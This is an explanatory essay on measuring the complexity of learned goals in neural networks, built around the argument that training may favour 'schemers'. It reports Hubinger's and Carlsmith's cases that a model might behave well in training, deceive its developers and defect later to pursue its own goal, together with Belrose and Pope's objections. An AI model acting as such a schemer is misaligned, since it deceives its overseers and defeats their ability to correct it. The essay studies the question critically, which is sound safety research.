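# Measuring the complexity of a learned goal or representation inside a neural network

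## The claim that complexity measurements are meant to test

The complexity of a learned goal or representation in a neural network can mean how many bits are needed to describe it, how many parameters it takes up, or how precisely those parameters must be set. Researchers have several procedures for measuring it. Interest in these procedures within AI safety comes largely from the argument that training favours simple goals, and that a goal that leads a model to deceive its developers can be simpler than the goal they intended. If the argument is right, the difference in complexity between the two goals should be measurable.

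### Parameters, activations and inductive bias

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, which stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. A representation is the pattern of activations that carries a piece of information, such as the colour of an object in a picture.

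Training sets the network's parameters. The developers choose a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on a set of examples. Gradient descent then computes whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples each time.

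Training examples are usually consistent with more than one rule. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022), gives a simple example. Suppose that every picture in one class shows a blue shape of one kind, and every picture in the other class shows a red shape of another kind. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both classify the training set without error. They give different results only after training, on a picture that pairs the first shape with the second colour. The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it settle on one such rule over the other.

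In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled version of this test. They built training sets of simple drawn objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, with the same number of categories for every cue. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue does. Two of the three architectures got almost exactly these scores. The third, a ResNet, also relied most on colour but learned to use some of the other cues. The ranking of cues held over ten random initialisations. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, though the difference was less marked.

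Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to colour being the simpler cue. The data also matter. TurnTrout, commenting on Hubinger's talk, pointed out that image classifiers rely on texture partly because training crops the pictures so tightly that no whole shape remains. Hubinger replied that neither the data nor the bias alone determines what a network learns. That seems right, and it is the reason to hold the data equal across cues, as the experiment did.

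### The simplicity argument for scheming

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. During training it behaves the same way as a model with the intended goal, so the loss cannot distinguish the two. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, as it does with colour and shape. Hubinger considers two accounts of that bias. In the first, the outcome depends heavily on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. In the second, training runs converge on much the same simple solution whatever route they take. The simplicity argument below applies to the second account.

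1. Among models that fit the training data equally well, training favours those that implement simpler algorithms.
2. A model's complexity is roughly the complexity of its world model, plus that of its procedure for finding good actions, plus that of its goal. Every capable model needs about the same world model and procedure, so only the goal makes a difference.
3. An aligned model has to contain the intended goal, or something that reliably points to it, and the cost of this grows with the complexity of what the developers want.
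4. Many different goals would motivate scheming, because almost any long-term goal gives a model that understands its situation a reason to perform well in training.
5. The simplest of these many goals may therefore be simpler than the intended goal, and training would then favour a schemer.

Carlsmith (2023) examines the argument most fully in *Scheming AIs*, a book-length report on whether such models will arise. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for the first step is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to improve performance in other ways. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) adds empirical support by summarising work on networks with random parameters. In these networks, simple functions take up far more of the parameter space than complex ones, and the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as proxies for its complexity increase.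 The same work found network settings that weaken this bias towards simple functions, so the bias is not a universal law.

It is less clear how far this evidence applies to goals. One common explanation of the bias is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simplicity predicts well. Carlsmith notes that this gives no comparable reason for a model's goals to be simple, since there is no true goal for it to predict. There is also doubt about the explanation itself. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but recent accounts of neural networks rely on the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof.

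The second and third steps drew objections early on. Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, observed that a schemer must represent the training objective in full to perform well on purpose. If the objective is already in the world model, an aligned model's goal can refer to it, and the supposed saving in complexity mostly disappears. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to reason about when to comply and when to defect, which may take extra parameters. Hubinger grants that this reasoning makes a schemer slower to run, but he thinks it adds nothing to the length of the algorithm.

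Belrose and Pope use a parody to attack the form of the whole argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that has merely memorised its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as giving a constant answer, so by the same reasoning training should tend to produce memorising networks, which it generally does not. The parody leaves out the information needed to store the memorised answers. In their example of a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems, a memorising network has to store 992 answers at about 14 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits, all of which a short rule for adding would replace. A fair comparison counts the whole algorithm, but the argument for scheming counts only the goal, so the same correction applies to it.

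According to a reply in the discussion below their essay, counting goals and comparing their simplicity are equivalent. Suppose that a goal is encoded in ten binary digits. A goal that needs only three digits set correctly leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings implement it. A goal that needs eight set correctly leaves two free, so 2² = 4 settings implement it. The simpler goal needs five fewer digits and is therefore 2⁵ = 32 times as common. The critics dispute whether real training samples the settings anywhere near evenly, and *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) shows that the dispute is still open.

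Hubinger measures in bits how strongly inductive bias prefers the deceptive model, and describes developers as being that many bits "underwater". He thinks modest changes to training might overcome ten bits, which is a factor of about a thousand, but that ten thousand bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. He did not claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the advantage may be very small. He points out that strong selection for simplicity alone could give a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins the goal of maximising hydrogen, if hydrogen were the simplest long-term target in its world model. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that training makes the things it deals with easier to adopt as goals, but that would help the intended goal too. Carlsmith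 puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed and situationally aware model trained by standard methods, mainly for reasons other than simplicity. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Three senses of "simple"

Much of the disagreement turns on a word. Carlsmith separates three senses of it.

The first sense is re-writing simplicity, which is measured by the length of the network's algorithm when written as a program in a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly has this sense in mind. It assumes that what the network does can be described more briefly than by listing its parameters.

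The second is parameter simplicity, measured by the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers it because it doesn't require an outside programming language and concerns a resource that training has to allocate. He doesn't specify how to count the parameters.

He calls the third trivial simplicity. Here "simpler" means "more probable beforehand", and the number of bits a description takes is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. In a town of a thousand equally suspect people, "the murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit. A description that fits one resident in sixteen takes four. Calling schemers simpler in this sense only restates the claim that training is likely to produce them.

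No measurement can test the claim in that form. A test needs separate measurements of how simple a goal is and how often training arrives at it, so that the two could fail to match. Trivial simplicity uses the same number for both. One could train a thousand networks and count the schemers, and the result would be well worth knowing, but simplicity would not explain it. Belrose and Pope make a related complaint about description length. They argue that in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, the likely hypotheses are short by construction, and intuitions about which goals sound simple are irrelevant.

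### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard formal version of re-writing simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal computer U, which can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a short loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full.

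The value of K depends on U. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c for every string. The constant is the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. Theorists usually disregard it, which is reasonable for long strings because a translator of 2,000 bits hardly affects a comparison between one million bits and ten million. But if two goals differ by fifty bits, roughly the upper limit in one of Carlsmith's estimates, changing the machine could reverse their order. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) names this as the theory's main limitation, since on finite data one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity.

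The Levin bound is a theorem that seems to connect K with training. Under this bound, randomly drawn parameters implement a function f with probability at most 2^(−K(f) + c), so complex functions must be rare. Carlsmith suspects that this is nearly empty, because the description of a function may use the distribution of parameters itself, and whatever is common under a distribution then has a short description. He gives more weight to experiments that score functions with Lempel–Ziv complexity, an ordinary compression measure chosen without reference to the network. Simple functions were more probable in those experiments, which the choice of measure did not guarantee.

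### The two-part code

Real data are rarely the exact output of a short rule, so statisticians often use a code in two parts. The sender first transmits a model M, then whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the data D:

total length = L(M) + L(D given M)

Return to the coloured shapes. Sender and receiver both have 1,000 pictures, and only the sender has the labels. Sent one by one, the labels cost 1,000 bits. Suppose instead that in the agreed language the colour rule costs 20 bits and the shape rule 60. After the rule, the sender states how many pictures break it (10 bits) and which ones they are. Picking out k pictures from 1,000 takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. If the shape rule has no exceptions, the totals are these:

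| Pictures that break the colour rule | Total with the colour rule | Total with the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 bits | 70 bits |
| 4 | 65 bits | 70 bits |
| 5 | 73 bits | 70 bits |
| 10 | 108 bits | 70 bits |

Five exceptions in a thousand are enough to outweigh a threefold advantage in rule length. In the top row, however, both rules fit perfectly, so the second part of the code is the same for both. The whole difference comes from the rule lengths, 20 and 60, which depend on the language in which the two parties agreed to write rules. The comparison between an aligned goal and a deceptive one is a case like the top row, as long as the schemer behaves well in training.

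### Why measurement needs proxies

No program can compute K for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for x, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints, but some programs run forever, and no general method identifies them. Suppose some program could compute K. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that longer program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

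The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x), but upper bounds are not enough to rank goals by complexity. If the shortest known descriptions of two goals are 300 and 200 bits long, the first goal may still have an undiscovered description of 150 bits.

Researchers therefore measure something related that they can compute. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Scimeca and colleagues looked for the least complex function that could memorise a cue's labels to within a small error, and the resulting estimates agreed well with the order in which networks preferred the cues. Researchers use four families of such proxies for the insides of a network.

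- Probe description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a property's labels with the help of a small classifier that reads the network's activations.
- The local learning coefficient expresses how fast the volume of nearly equally good parameters shrinks around a solution as the tolerated loss falls.
- Compressibility is the extent to which one can coarsen or remove a network's parameters before its loss rises by a set amount.
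- Feature counts come from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and give the number of entries that a concept or behaviour takes up.

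## Choosing what to measure: concept, goal, policy or whole network

Before applying any of these proxies to a goal, a researcher has to decide which part of the model to measure. Hubinger describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through levels to reach a gold coin. The coin was always at the far edge of the training levels, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin. He adds that researchers who looked inside game-playing agents found a coin detector connected to the agent's actions. In an agent like that, a researcher could measure any of five things.

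- The concept is the representation of something in the world, such as a gold coin. It belongs to the world model, and an agent can have it without wanting coins.
- The pointer is the link that makes a concept guide action. Here it is whatever connects the coin detector to the choice of moves.
- The planning is the computation that finds actions to serve the goal, such as a route around an obstacle.
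- The policy is the complete mapping from situations to actions, however the network computes it.
- The whole network is every parameter, including those that have nothing to do with coins.

An agent that avoids coins needs the same coin detector as an agent that seeks them, so measuring the detector's complexity would give the same result for two opposite goals.

### The object the simplicity argument needs

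The simplicity argument is about the pointer, since the world model and the planning are assumed to be the same in an aligned model and a schemer. Hubinger offers this division as a convenient picture and doesn't expect real models to match it exactly.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with colleagues, defines the relevant quantity as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". This is a conditional complexity. K(g | w) is the length of the shortest program that prints the goal g when it receives the world model w for free. A library works in a similar way. A short shelf mark identifies a novel to someone standing in the building, but someone without a copy needs the whole text. Up to a small correction, the two complexities add up:

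K(w, g) ≈ K(w) + K(g | w)

If an aligned model and a schemer share a world model w, comparing their complexities cancels K(w) and leaves the difference between K(aligned goal | w) and K(deceptive goal | w).

The size of that difference depends on what the developers want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes an exception for models intended only to predict text, because that goal is simple enough to compete with the simplest long-term goals. An aligned predictor may therefore incur no penalty for its alignment. Carlsmith is unsure why prediction error should count as much simpler than, for example, the reward in the current training episode.

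### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith estimates both the full cost of a concept and the conditional cost of pointing at it.

To estimate how many parameters a whole concept takes up, suppose that a model uses at most 1% of its trillion parameters, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose own goal needed a single parameter would save 999,999 by leaving honesty out, which is about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative because an unabridged English dictionary has around 500,000 words. With 500,000 concepts in the same ten billion parameters, each would take up only 20,000. If concepts share parameters, leaving one out would save even less.

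But a schemer must represent honesty too, because it also has to represent the training objective. Therefore, only the conditional complexity can favour one of the models.

To estimate a goal's complexity given the world model, suppose that the world model contains 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts, any of which could become a goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing at the intended goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest scheming goal, which is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

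This estimate needs several assumptions:

- The intended goal is a single entry in the world model. A goal that combined three concepts could take 150 bits, plus whatever it takes to say how to weigh them.
- Its address is of about average length, and the model's way of addressing concepts is close to the most efficient one.
- One parameter stores one bit.
- A pointer works like an address in a database. Carlsmith himself warns against relying much on this picture.

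In Carlsmith's hypothetical example of the database picture, "pleasure" takes 23 parameters to represent and is entry 15, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection and impermanence, takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355. Written in binary, the two entry numbers have 4 and 17 digits. Wabi-sabi therefore takes more than 400 times as many parameters to store, but only 13 more bits to point to. Even this small difference exists only because the picture gives simple concepts low numbers, and Carlsmith points out that this ordering needs an explanation.

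He thinks the simplicity argument is stronger if it leaves out storage and is based only on how easily training can turn an existing concept into a goal. Many goals would motivate scheming, so some of them may happen to be easy to create this way. If the intended goal is at location 12,634, its address has 14 binary digits, while the address of any scheming goal among the first hundred entries has at most 7.

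Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because simpler goals free up parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling, 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the chance that training arrives at a goal, 50 extra bits make the goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith's comparison with the model's total capacity is reassuring only under the first explanation. The experiments on randomly drawn parameters are closer to the second, because probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity, but they measured whole functions, not pointers.

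Both estimates also assume that planning takes the same number of parameters in each model. If a schemer's extra reasoning needs parameters of its own, as Carlsmith thinks it may, even a tiny circuit could cancel out a saving of 50. Hubinger's contrary view assumes that the schemer works out its reasoning afresh on each run, so that the conclusions exist only in its activations, and that its planner is already general enough to do this. In his comment on Hubinger's talk, Kirk questioned part of that assumption, arguing that a model can have a long-term goal only if its world model and planner can handle the long term, and that an aligned model may manage with less.

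Networks may not have a separate pointer at all. Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a fully interchangeable goal is inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that even an explicit objective may describe a system's behaviour poorly. In their example, a hospital system has a language model propose many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that, with enough proposals, the system would choose plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A researcher could easily find this system's objective and measure it accurately, but would learn little about its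 policy.

### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Belrose and Pope prefer to treat a goal as a summary of behaviour. On that view, a researcher might infer the goal from the policy and then measure the goal's complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show a problem with this approach. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π.

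Many pairs fit any given policy. Take an agent that collects every coin it can reach:

- Its planner may choose the best actions for a reward function that favours coins.
- Its planner may choose the worst actions for a reward function that penalises coins. The two reversals cancel out.
- Its planner may ignore the reward function and always produce this policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
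- Its planner may take the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for exactly the actions this policy takes and 0 for all others.

A preference for simplicity does not reliably pick out the sensible pair. Suppose that the shortest description of the policy is 1,000 bits long. Every pair that fits must contain about that much information, since running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy. The last two pairs consist of the policy and a short piece of extra code. If that code takes 30 bits, each pair takes at most 1,030 bits, which is close to the minimum. The pair whose reward function penalizes coins and whose planner minimizes reward is almost the same length as the pair that rewards coins and maximizes reward, because only two signs differ.

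The complexity of the goal alone varies far more, from almost no bits for a reward function that is zero everywhere to about 1,000 bits for one that rewards exactly what the policy does. Behaviour therefore constrains the total complexity of planner and goal but barely constrains how that total is divided between them.

The proof requires a programming language in which the conversions between pairs are short, which is not true of some contrived languages. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that including running time in the measure of complexity makes no real difference. They also conjecture that the pair people would judge correct is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each of the agent's biases in detail. Their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative and concern humans, but the proof applies to any agent.

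The result holds even when the observer knows the policy in every situation, so further tests alone can't remove the ambiguity. Tests can help if the observer also assumes something about how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and show that the observer can't derive them from observation alone.

They also suggest that the agent's internal workings might help, using an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls, which will win her the money unless Bob has four tens. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing. The algorithm for winning money estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they exceed one half. The algorithm for flattering Bob estimates her chances from his behaviour, which is confident, and calls if they are below one half. Both algorithms produce the same action, but reading the one she uses would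 show which goal she has, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest.

### Looking for goals inside networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals, because different systems may implement the same goal in radically different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two groups of random points, but the groups' means and variances differed between tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable test, both linear and non-linear classifiers performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they grant that the classifiers' inductive bias may have caused the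 failure.

The result does not support that conclusion. A network's weights determine its output on every input. If the two tasks require different boundaries between the groups, the task can be identified from a network's outputs on a fixed set of points, so the weights must contain that information. If one boundary works for both tasks, the networks may have learned the same function, which would leave no difference to find.

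Raw weights are also hard to classify because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the function, and ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A linear network with a hidden layer has even more equivalent sets of weights. It computes W₂W₁, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices, and AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ give the same product for any invertible matrix A. A classifier with at most 1,000 examples would have to learn to ignore these differences. Networks without a hidden layer don't have these symmetries, but then chance performance would be hard to explain unless one boundary worked for both tasks. Repeating the test with the networks' outputs, or with W₂W₁, would help separate these explanations.

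Other researchers have extracted such information from raw weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 networks under varied conditions and found that even a short run of consecutive weights revealed a great deal about how a network had been trained. *MLDS* (2021) reports a test closer to Rajcic and Søgaard's, in which classifiers had to identify the source of a network's training data from its complete list of weights. One classifier, a small neural network, was right 99–100% of the time with five possible sources and 46% of the time with a hundred, where chance would give 1%. These scores may depend partly on how similar the networks were at the start of training, but they rule out a general claim that raw weights reveal nothing about the task.

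Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objections still hold. First, a classifier that finds a goal in one network may fail on another that implements the same goal differently. Second, it's often unclear how finely to specify a goal. Winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, and the second has a longer description, but a player's behaviour may fit both. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

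Researchers who think that goals have a location inside networks usually probe activations. They train and test the probe on the same network, so the order of the units doesn't matter. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers used probes to find representations of the agent's plans, then altered its activations to make it adopt a different plan. Interventions on the agent's own route succeeded in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% with randomly initialised probes. Interventions on the boxes' routes succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32%. The random probes gave very variable results, but the difference is large enough to show that the representations guide what the agent does.

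*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the probing to a language model that moves around a grid. Probes recovered the agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves. The model's activations contained more of the longer-term plan before it reasoned about its next step, and mainly information about the next action afterwards.

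This is good evidence that researchers can locate concepts and plans. It is weaker evidence about pointers, because a schemer that solved puzzles only to satisfy its developers would also need to represent the target and a route to it. To identify a model's final goal, a researcher would have to find out why the model adopted the target. None of the proxies directly measures this link between the final goal and the target, so the table gives an indirect method for the pointer.

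| Object | Proxies that can measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Probe description length; number of sparse autoencoder latents | A model can know a concept without pursuing it |
| Pointer | Difference in learning coefficient or compressed size between two models with the same world model | The two models must differ only in their goals |
| Planning | Learning coefficient restricted to the weights that plan; number of those weights one can remove before planning fails | One must first find the weights |
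| Policy | Increase in learning coefficient or compressed size when a trigger adds a second behaviour | Many goals fit the same policy |
| Whole network | Local learning coefficient; compressibility | The world model may account for nearly all of the total |

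## Measuring how easily a probe reads a property: description length

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, while the network's parameters stay fixed. For years they used the probe's accuracy on new examples to measure how well the network represents the property. But a probe can score almost as well on a network with random weights, or on meaningless labels.

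Hewitt and Liang used meaningless labels to demonstrate the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred (for example, "dog" might always count as a verb). No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

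A linear probe, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the activations, was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the one with 1,000 hidden units. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed the accuracy on real labels.

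Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all of ELMo's weights with random ones, except those in the first layer, which holds one fixed vector per word. A probe for parts of speech still scored 95.7%, compared with 97.8% on the trained network. Random weights can mix information about neighbouring words without destroying it, and a large probe with enough examples can learn to undo the mixing.

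### The online code

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the description length of the labels. As in the two-part code, both sender and receiver have the inputs, here the network's activations, but only the sender has the labels. If both also had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send: 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.15 bits when it is 0.9 and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add many bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the code must also give it a way to obtain one.

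The online code, also called the prequential code, does so without sending the probe:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point, its training procedure and a division of the labels into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block without a model, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same starting point, so they get identical probes.
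4. The sender encodes the next block with that probe's probabilities. Both then train a new probe on the longer record, and they continue until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ stands for the probe's parameters after training on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ given their activations), for i from 1 to S − 1.

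Dividing n log₂ K, the cost of sending every label without a model, by this total gives the compression.

Take 1,024 labels with two possible values, and two representations, A and B, of the same inputs.

| Labels in the block | Labels already sent | Bits per label with A | Bits per label with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
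| 512 | 512 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 358.4 bits | 460.8 bits |

Without a model, the labels would take 1,024 bits to encode, so the compression is 2.86 with A and 2.22 with B. Both probes end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy if a probe is well calibrated and equally confident in every answer. Accuracy after training would therefore show no difference. The 102.4-bit difference in the totals comes from the middle blocks, where only the probe on A has learned the pattern so far.

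The online code indirectly includes the bits needed to describe the probe, because poor early predictions make the labels take more bits to encode. Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe trained on all of them. If that probe also has a loss of 0.2 bits per label, the labels take 204.8 bits, which leaves 153.6 bits for the probe on A and 256 for the probe on B.

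*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this subtraction some theoretical support. It proves that such an excess, called the regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, under a code based on which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce. This code gives short descriptions to parameters that training readily finds. When the network is frozen, the code depends only on the probe's own training algorithm, so the comparison with the network's behaviour isn't circular. Belrose and Pope's objection that description length makes likely hypotheses short by construction would apply if the code were based on the algorithm that trained the network.

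### The variational code

In the variational code, the sender does transmit the probe, but only as precisely as the predictions require. The two parties agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's parameters. The sender then chooses a second distribution β, which is wide for parameters that can vary without harm and narrow for those that can't. The total is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ given xᵢ)].

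The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ, given the activations xᵢ, when the parameters θ are drawn from β. Suppose α is uniform between −1 and 1 for a single weight. If the weight works equally well anywhere in an interval of width 0.25, describing it takes log₂(2/0.25) = 3 bits. If it has to lie in an interval of width 0.002, describing it takes about 10 bits.

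The probe's description length depends on α, just as the length of a rule depends on the agreed language, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) identifies this dependence as a main problem with simple two-part codes. The online code avoids the choice of α, although its result depends on the training procedure. It's also easier to use, because it needs only an ordinary probe trained several times. The variational code, however, can show what kind of probe the task requires. Voita and Titov chose an α that favours removing units, so training also prunes the probe.

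### Real labels, random labels and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated the test with random parts of speech, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for real labels and the second is for random ones. Layer 0 contains the fixed word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
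| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels took over 60% more bits under either code. The pruned probes were also larger for random labels. At layer 1, the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for real labels.

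Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length.

The comparison with random weights covered seven tasks, including naming the type of a phrase and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained network on every task and at both upper layers. At layer 1, part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, and phrase types took 570 and 1,081. The variational code was also shorter for the trained network, except at layer 2 on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where it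 took 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The general agreement between the codes is still reassuring, because earlier work on images had found variational codes to be much longer than online ones.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute most of the original problem to the test data. In one standard part-of-speech test, 97% of the test items also occurred in the training set, always with the same label, so a probe could label them correctly from memory. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed such items from 17 datasets. In 11 of these, the probe's accuracy fell further with random weights than with trained ones. On a test of dividing sentences into phrases, it fell by 32% with a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT and by 10% with the trained version. They conclude that description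 length isn't inherently better than accuracy. Measuring description length seems to me compatible with removing repeated items, since it penalises memorisation and removing the items takes away the opportunity for it. But a researcher who leaves the repeated items in may mistake the effects of repetition in the data for structure in the network.

Researchers still use control labels on newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success varied with the activation's position in the reasoning, so the paper made its control labels by shuffling the real ones among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding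 and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with random labels to study a time-series model.

### Predicting which feature fine-tuning adopts

If a short description length reflects an inductive bias, it should predict what a network learns when more than one feature fits its training data. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* on language models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

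In each dataset, a target feature determined the correct label, and a spurious feature usually appeared with the target feature. For example, the target feature might be a verb that agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, but changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one.

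The experiment had two separate measurements:

- For each feature, the researchers trained a classifier to detect it and computed the online code length. They divided the spurious feature's length by the target's, so a high ratio means that the target is relatively easy to extract.
- They fine-tuned the model on datasets in which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples had only the spurious feature. They recorded the smallest share at which the model classified new sentences almost perfectly.

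The first test of the design used a small network that read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always that the sequence contained a 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the target feature was that the sequence contained a 1 (0.29 kilobits), the network learned it even though only 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples to the spurious feature. The network failed to learn whether the first and last numbers were equal (398 kilobits), even with a large share of counterexamples.

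They compared 20 pairs of features in English sentences. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, which are all pretrained language models, and −0.58 for a simpler network built on fixed word vectors. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned it even if the two always occurred together in training.

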